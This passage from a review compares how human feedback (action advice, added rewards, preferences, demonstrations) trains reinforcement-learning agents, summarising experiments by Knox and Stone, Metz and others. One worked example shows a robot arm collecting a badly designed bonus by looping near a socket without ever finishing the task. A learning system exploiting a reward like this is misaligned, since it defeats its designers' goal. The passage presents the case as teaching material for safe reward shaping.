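Combining the two signals did better than either alone in four of these games and tied with imitation in Alien. But the labeller had learned from the same rewards that the learner received. The scores therefore show that a better-trained helper speeds up learning, but they are much weaker evidence that corrections can repair a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. A driving simulation tested such repair more directly, using several reward functions that differed from the labeller's. ICoPro reliably learned to drive like the labeller, while a learner given only rewards was unstable and often settled on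 worse driving.

The simulated labeller was also unusually good at choosing which step to correct. In each stretch, it picked the step where, by its own estimates, there was the most to gain, whereas a person might notice a striking mistake and miss a more harmful one. ICoPro still performed well when up to a quarter of the named actions were random, but those labels came at well-chosen moments. In a further test, the labellers were worse at choosing both the moment and the action, and ICoPro still overcame their mistakes in most cases.

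Jiang and colleagues also ran a small test with 500 labels from real people. In the driving task, the reward only penalised crashes. The car trained with both the labels and this reward overtook others at high speed, which the researchers never achieved with the reward alone, and crashed in 22% of attempts. A car that only imitated the same labels was slightly slower and crashed in 41%. Neither drove well, but adding the reward clearly improved on imitation alone.

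### Access to the reward

An expert can give reward feedback only if they can change the reward before the learner uses it and the learner is still learning. The taxi's remote worker and the software agent's user may be unable to change the reward, because the company that trains the system controls it. An expert may therefore control neither the actions nor the rewards, which leaves only advice and later corrections.

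Access to the reward isn't much use unless the expert also knows its scale. A deduction of 1 matters if success earns 1, but hardly at all if it earns 1,000. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested an earlier method by Peng's group that, like PVP4Real, uses fixed values of +1 and −1. It scored much lower than ICoPro in the Atari games, with or without the game's rewards. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed values, which cannot adapt to games with different rewards. The fixed values worked well on Peng and colleagues' robots, where there was no other reward to conflict with.

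Seraj and colleagues' division therefore leaves out some of the choices. An expert who controls the action can make binding recommendations, and one who has access to the reward can impose penalties. An expert may have either, both or neither, and in all four cases can offer corrections if someone is willing to train the agent on them.

### When the machine advises and the person acts

In the reverse arrangement, a program recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a program's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. However, their changes raised profits for products whose sales were growing, probably because the program had little past data on those products.

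Advice that would be best if people always followed it can be worse than none if they follow it only sometimes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with a small decision problem, which one can read as a choice between a doctor's usual treatment and a new one. With one discount factor, the usual treatment is worth 0.50. The new one is worth 0.55, but only with the right follow-up, which the doctor wouldn't choose without advice.

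If the doctor has a 50% chance of following each piece of advice, the average result is about 0.28, because the doctor sometimes starts the new treatment and then continues it wrongly. Even at 90%, the average is 0.46. The program should recommend the new treatment only if the doctor follows more than 95% of its advice. The same risk exists when a person advises a machine that may refuse the advice, if the advice is a plan that works only when every step is followed.

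*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the probability of following advice depend on the situation and the action, and adds an option to stay silent. Silence can help because, in the model, the person takes an advised action with probability θ and otherwise does something else. If a player would have moved up 80% of the time anyway and θ is 0.7, advising the player to move up lowers that probability to 70%. People may not be this contrary, but constant advice is also annoying, so the model deducts a fixed penalty for each piece of advice.

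Chen and colleagues tested this on a simple game in which a bird collects stars and avoids walls. One simulated player was good at collecting stars and the other at avoiding walls. With a penalty of 0.3 per piece of advice, the program mostly stayed silent where each player was already competent. Because the players were simulated, the test doesn't show how well a program could estimate a real person's θ or whether that person would welcome the silence.

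*Narrowing Action Choices*, which appeared at a conference in May 2026, avoids the problem of refusal by removing some options. In its experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games in which a fire spreads across a 10 × 10 forest. At each step, the player puts out one burning square. An AI agent scores the burning squares, and the system lets the player choose only among those that score close enough to the best. If the scores are 1, 0.95 and 0.6 and the permitted gap is 0.1, the player can usually choose between the first two. A gap of 0 leaves almost no choice, and a gap of 1 leaves every option open.

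With the best gap, around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people who played without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. The agent alone was therefore already about 27% better than unaided players, so most of the gain came from preventing poor choices, and the players themselves added little. Their contribution may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers appear to have picked the best of about 40 settings and tested it on the same games.

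The players did not need to be good at judging when to trust the AI, because the system had made that decision for them. This worked in a game where the AI was much stronger than most of the players and its list usually included a good move. If the list had left out the best square, a player could have seen the mistake but not corrected it.

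## Action advice compared with rewards, preferences and demonstrations

The best kind of feedback depends partly on what the expert knows and partly on whether the feedback is meant to protect the learner, speed up its training or define its goal. Some experts can't name a good action but can tell whether the last one worked, while others can do the whole task and would rather demonstrate it than comment on someone else's attempt.

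In preference learning, a person compares two attempts at a task, such as two ways of inserting a plug, and a program fits a reward function to many such choices. The usual model gives the probability that the person prefers the first attempt as

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the estimated total rewards of the two attempts. If the totals are 3 and 2, the model expects the person to prefer the first attempt 73% of the time. If people choose it more often than that, the program widens the gap between its estimates. The learner then trains on the fitted reward. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this method has become so common that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from preferences.

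The table compares preferences with the other main kinds of feedback. N is the number of possible actions and T is the number of steps in a demonstration.

| Question | Action recommendation | Added rewards | Preferences | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the expert know? | A good action for the current situation | Whether an action or its result was good | Which of two attempts was better | How to do the task |
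| When must the feedback arrive? | Before the action, if the learner is to carry it out | After the action, but soon enough to match the two | At any time after both attempts | Usually before training |
| How much can one answer convey? | log₂ N bits | 1 bit for approval or rejection, 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 | 1 bit | T × log₂ N bits |
| Does it prevent harm during learning? | Yes, if it is binding and correct | Only through better choices later | Only through better choices later | Only through a better starting policy |
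| Does it alter the goal? | No, but it can keep the learner from the best action | Yes, unless the bonus has a special form or fades | It supplies the goal, including any errors of judgement | Imitation replaces the goal with similarity to the expert |
| Can the learner surpass the expert? | Yes, if it has a task reward and may depart from the advice | Yes | Yes, as far as the expert can recognise better attempts | Rarely by imitation alone |

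A learner can surpass its expert only if it has some signal other than the expert's own performance to distinguish better actions from worse ones. The task reward can provide this signal, and so can a person's judgement of attempts they could not have made themselves. A penalty for departing from human examples makes it harder to surpass the expert, as it did in the ReF-HIL tests.

### How much one answer conveys

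The information in an answer is how much it narrows down the possibilities, and one bit halves them. If 1,024 actions are equally likely to be the right one, an expert who names it conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

An expert who only approves or rejects actions conveys at most 1 bit per answer, and usually much less. If the learner proposes one of the 1,024 actions at random, the expert will almost certainly reject it, so the average answer conveys only about 0.01 bits. A learner that never repeats a rejected action would need about 512 answers on average to find the right one.

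Well-chosen questions close much of this gap. If the actions are 1,024 positions along a line and get steadily worse on both sides of the best one, asking the expert to compare positions 512 and 513 rules out half the line. Repeating this finds the best position in ten comparisons. There is no such shortcut for 1,024 unrelated tags.

Naming an action can also take longer than judging one. If an expert needs 20 seconds to name the right action and 2 seconds to answer a well-chosen yes-or-no question, both methods convey half a bit per second.

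People also make more mistakes when they have to name an action. With H(q) for the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, an expert who names the right action with probability q, and otherwise names one of the others at random, conveys

10 − H(q) − (1 − q) × log₂ 1,023

At q = 0.8, this is about 7.3 bits, while a yes-or-no answer with the same accuracy conveys at most 0.28 bits. An expert who names the right action only 6% of the time conveys about as much as that yes-or-no answer.

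A learner that obeyed such an expert would be wrong 94% of the time. But if the expert's mistakes are random, a learner that collected several hundred answers about the same situation could identify the right action, because the expert would name it far more often than any other. Poor recommendations can therefore be useful evidence even when following them directly would be harmful.

Longer answers can convey more information. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) counts the possible answers to different kinds of question. With four actions, a demonstration of 50 steps is one of 4⁵⁰ possible sequences, so it can convey up to 100 bits. Real demonstrations convey less, because each step is largely predictable from the one before. A person who ranks five attempts picks one of 120 orders, which is about 6.9 bits. A choice between two attempts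 conveys at most 1 bit, however long the attempts are.

The learner must also be able to use the information. An operator might say, "You're pushing too hard because the cable has snagged." This comment contains the fault, its cause and a hint about the remedy, but it's useless to a program that accepts only a number. Metz and colleagues describe a tension between feedback that lets people express what they know and feedback that an agent can learn from.

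### How added rewards change the goal

A well-meant bonus can make a bad policy the best one. Suppose an arm earns 1 for inserting a plug, which ends the task, and an operator adds 0.5 each time the arm moves the plug up to the socket. With γ = 0.9, moving there and inserting the plug is worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

But the arm can also move up to the socket, back away and return, without ever inserting the plug. It collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth

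0.5 / (1 − 0.9²) = 2.63

The operator wanted to encourage progress and has instead made it more profitable never to finish.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every situation a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the old situation and s′ the new one. In the example, the potential could be 0.5 at the socket and 0 everywhere else, including after the task ends. Moving up to the socket then earns 0.45, and backing away costs 0.5. After discounting, these cancel exactly, so going back and forth is worth nothing. Inserting the plug is worth 0.9 from the starting position, the same as without any bonus.

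This works for any choice of potential. Over a whole attempt, each situation's potential is added once and subtracted once, except the starting situation's, which is only subtracted. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and their order stays the same. Knox and Stone (2010) explain in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* that, under a few assumptions, a fixed bonus must have this form to guarantee that the best policies stay the best.

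Human experts find it difficult to provide a potential because it scores situations, while people usually judge actions. Approving of a move to the left, for example, doesn't indicate how good it is to be on the left. A designer can instead let the bonus fade over time, so that the agent's goal is wrong only temporarily.

A restriction on actions causes a different kind of error. Suppose three movements earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and an expert wrongly forbids the best one. The rewards for the other two are still accurate, so the learner correctly finds that 0.6 is better than 0.4. But it earns 0.3 less than it could on every attempt while the ban lasts, and it can't detect this loss from its own experience.

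If the expert penalises the best movement instead of banning it, a penalty of 0.2 leaves it ahead at 0.7. Any penalty above 0.3 drops it below the movement worth 0.6, and the learner switches to that one, as it would under the ban. The mistake is easier to discover with a penalty, though, if the system stores the task reward separately, because the designer can look up what the penalised movement earned. A movement banned from the start has no such record.

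### The same approval in different parts of the learner

Knox and Stone compared these effects by using the same human feedback in several ways. Their first experiment used mountain car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car receives a reward of −1 at every step until it gets there. People watched the car and pressed one button to approve and another to disapprove. From this feedback, TAMER learned to predict how much a person would approve of each action in each situation.

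The researchers took the predictions from two of 19 trainers, one with roughly average results and one with the best, and combined them with SARSA in eight ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) repeated the test with the four most successful ways and added a second task, balancing a pole upright on a cart. The four methods and their results are below, where Ĥ is the predicted approval and β is its weight.

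| Method | How it uses the approval | Mountain car | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ to the reward | Better than SARSA alone | No significant difference from SARSA |
| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ to the estimated values, both in choosing and in learning | Better than SARSA alone | Better than SARSA, but worse than the two methods below |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to the estimated values only in choosing | One of the two best | One of the two best |
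| Control sharing | Picks the most approved action with probability β, otherwise lets SARSA choose | One of the two best | One of the two best |

For example, suppose the car estimates a value of −100 for accelerating left and −99 for accelerating right, and the predicted approval is 0.9 for left and −0.6 for right. With β = 1, action biasing compares −99.1 for left with −99.6 for right, so the car goes left. It then learns from the true reward of −1. With reward shaping, the reward for the same step would be −0.1. If β were 2, it would be 0.8, and the car could increase its total reward by taking approved steps for as long as possible without reaching the top.

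Knox and Stone conclude that feedback works better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects how values are updated. This is the best evidence here for using feedback to influence the choice of action rather than the reward, because the human judgements were the same in every condition. The result also held across a range of weights, so it does not depend on a weight that happened to favour one method.

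However, the trainers judged actions and never recommended any, so the experiments show where in the learner to use a person's approval but not whether people should recommend actions instead. The two best methods also let the learner depart from the person's judgement, which binding recommendations do not allow. Both tasks were small, and the experiments used only one type of learner.

The potential-based version, which Knox and Stone tested in 2010, had the least influence of the eight. Its potential was the highest predicted approval in each situation. Knox and Stone suggest that approval helps a learner compare actions in a given situation, but gives little information about which situations are better to be in. A potential-based bonus is safe because it cannot change the goal, but it may do very little when it is built from approval feedback.

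Gradually reducing the weight also helped. In the 2010 tests, several of the successful methods cut it by 2% after each episode, leaving about 13% after 100 episodes. Most of the combinations that beat SARSA after 500 episodes also beat the level SARSA reached after 1,000, so the human feedback did more than speed up early learning.

The learner's initial estimates also mattered. SARSA alone did best when it started with every action valued at 0, far above its true value, because this led it to try everything. But a learner that starts this way and follows a person's guidance soon lowers its estimates for the actions it tries. The bad actions it has avoided are still valued at 0, so they look better, and the learner may turn to them when the guidance fades. Starting all the estimates at about −120 worked better with nearly all the methods, because a good action could then rise above the rest.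 High initial estimates could cause the same problem with recommended actions.

In the 2012 study, Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the learner was learning from the task reward. The weight of the trainer's approval depended on how recently the trainer had taught the learner in similar situations. In mountain car, action biasing used a maximum weight of 100, so a situation with a similarity of 0.9 to recent teaching would get a weight of 90, and one with a similarity of 0.05 would get 5. The weights faded everywhere if the trainer gave no further teaching.

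Learners with this help did better than SARSA alone in every condition. Even where the gap was smallest, they earned almost twice as much reward. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

### Judging a task without being able to do it

The best argument for rewards and preferences is that they require less skill from the teacher. Someone who crashes a simulated spacecraft every time can still see which of two landings was upright and between the flags. Allowing only people who can land it to teach would exclude most of the available teachers. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) make this argument for preferences and rankings in *GUIDE*, pointing out that demonstrations and corrections assume a person can control the agent and knows the task as an expert does.

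In their own system, a person watches the agent and moves a mouse over a window to score how well it is doing, on a continuous scale from −1 to +1. The system adds this score to the task reward at every step. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the person's scores so that it can provide them when the person stops.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 50 people who had no training in the tasks or the algorithms. The games were bowling, finding treasure in a maze and catching an opponent in a maze. Each person gave ten minutes of feedback per game, and the network supplied the scores for another ten minutes.

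In bowling, the feedback made little difference. In the two maze games, it raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same learner without feedback, and the learner reached the same level in half the time. The learner with feedback also did better than a version of TAMER that chose actions from the person's predicted scores, by up to 40 percentage points when averaged over all 50 people.

GUIDE, which added the scores to the task reward, beat the TAMER version, which used the scores to choose actions and ignored the task reward. Because of that second difference, the comparison does not show which use of the scores is better, even though the result seems to contradict Knox and Stone. In the treasure game, the agent lost 1 for every step and gained 10 for finding the treasure. Constant full approval would only have cancelled the step penalty, so praise alone could not make wandering more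 rewarding than finding the treasure.

The results show that untrained people can give useful scores. Most of the participants could probably have steered an agent through a maze themselves, so the study doesn't show that people can judge tasks they can't do. Nobody in the study gave action advice, so it also doesn't show whether ten minutes of advice would have taught the agent more than the scores did.

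Judgement still takes skill. Agents did better when their trainers scored higher on tests of perception and spatial reasoning, and agents taught by the 15 highest-scoring trainers came closest to the results of a reward function experts wrote by hand. The size of this effect is unclear, because the paper gives the correlation as 7.522, and a correlation can't be greater than 1.

Slow responses are a problem for scores as well as takeovers. To match each score to the right action, Zhang and colleagues shifted the scores back by two seconds in bowling and one second in the maze games, based on trials in which they were the trainers. Preferences avoid this problem because the person judges a whole recorded attempt, but they come too late to change what the agent does during that attempt.

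### What teachers do and what they find difficult

People sometimes use a reward button in ways that a learning algorithm isn't designed for. Thomaz and Breazeal found that they also use it to steer what the learner does next. If a teacher rewards an arm as it turns towards a socket, hoping that it will push, the algorithm credits the turn. Teachers may also press the button to encourage the learner, though a separate button for encouragement makes this less likely. Both uses can make a person's rewards look less accurate than their knowledge is.

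A trainer's standards also change during training, so a clumsy push might earn praise in the first minute and nothing in the tenth. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, COACH, that allows for this by treating a score as a judgement of how an action compares with the learner's current behaviour. Recommended actions are less vulnerable to changing standards because the right movement for a tilted plug doesn't depend on how well the arm has been doing.

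Teachers also want to see that their advice has an effect. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that, in a 2019 study by Krening and Feigh, satisfaction with teaching was closely related to how quickly the agent responded and whether it followed the advice. A learner that weighs advice against its own estimates may be right to refuse a poor recommendation, but a teacher who keeps seeing good ones refused may stop giving them. In the 2019 study's task, the teacher could see the whole situation, so the finding may not apply where part of it is hidden.

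Koppol and colleagues measured the effort more directly, with 144 people and two tasks. Half the participants worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with captions for photographs. Each person answered five questions of each of four kinds:

- They demonstrated the task, by flying the lander with four controls or typing a caption of their own.
- They gave a landing or a caption a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
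- They chose the better of two landings or captions.
- They marked the best part of a landing, or the part of the photograph that best supported a caption.

During each question, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. Slower reactions indicated that the question was taking more of their attention. Participants rated their effort, frustration and confidence as well.

Marking the best part was the most demanding and the least usable in both tasks. Demonstrations and thumbs were the least demanding, and preferences fell in between. The researchers had expected effort to rise with the number of possible answers, but demonstrations were less demanding than choosing between two videos, even though they allow far more answers.

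The caption task is the closer match to action recommendation, because typing a caption means naming one action out of a huge number. People found this easy, probably because anyone can say what a photograph shows. Naming the right drug or the right move in an unfamiliar game would be harder. The number of options therefore seems to matter less than whether the expert already has an answer in mind. Five questions are too few to show how tired people would get over an hour of teaching. Low effort also doesn't guarantee good feedback, since a participant can find the lander easy to fly and still crash it.

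### Learning a reward from six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared how well a learner does when different kinds of feedback are its only source of reward. They used ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving on a motorway. Trained programs supplied all the feedback, in six forms:

- a rating from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour
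- a choice between two stretches
- a demonstration
- a correction, which replaced a stretch with a better one from the same starting point
- a description, which gave a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- a choice between two such groups

For each form of feedback, the researchers generated 10,000 pieces, fitted a reward function to them and trained a new learner on that function. To fit the function, they converted demonstrations and corrections into preferences, ranking each correction above the original and each demonstration above random behaviour.

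No form of feedback was best in every environment. Descriptions and choices between descriptions usually gave the best results, but demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Other forms matched or beat ordinary preferences in many of the environments. In some environments, the learner did as well as the expert programs, but in others, every form led to much worse results than the true reward did.

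Descriptions may have succeeded partly because the feedback was simulated. The program calculated each description's score by averaging the true rewards of the situations and actions in the group, which no person could do. A human observer would have to estimate the score from general knowledge, and would probably find it difficult even to define the groups.

The forms of feedback also required very different amounts of effort for the same number of pieces. Most stretches lasted 50 steps, so 10,000 corrections contain up to 500,000 actions, while 10,000 preferences contain 10,000 choices. Giving each form the same amount of a person's time might change their ranking.

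The researchers also added errors to the feedback. These moved the reward functions learned from ratings and preferences further from the true reward, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. Moderate errors in corrections sometimes improved the learner's final performance. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors mainly affected pairs of similar quality and so made the program rely more on clearer differences.

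A learner could also do well with a reward function that hardly resembled the true one. For a simulated humanoid, the function learned from demonstrations had a low correlation with the true reward but led to nearly expert performance. A four-legged robot got poor results despite a high correlation. Correlation with the true reward is therefore a poor test of whether a kind of feedback is useful. A function that works despite a low correlation might still fail in a new environment, which these experiments did not test.

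Combining all six forms of feedback did not reliably help. Averaging the six reward functions matched the best single form for one running robot, but did no better than the typical single form for a walking robot.

The feedback in all these experiments came from stored behaviour, before the new learner took its first step. The experiments compare corrections and preferences as information about a goal, so they leave out the main advantage of a recommendation that arrives in time to be carried out. Metz and colleagues also leave language models to future work. The relative effort of giving corrections and preferences may be different there, because a person can rewrite a sentence or a command far more easily than the movements of a robot's joints.
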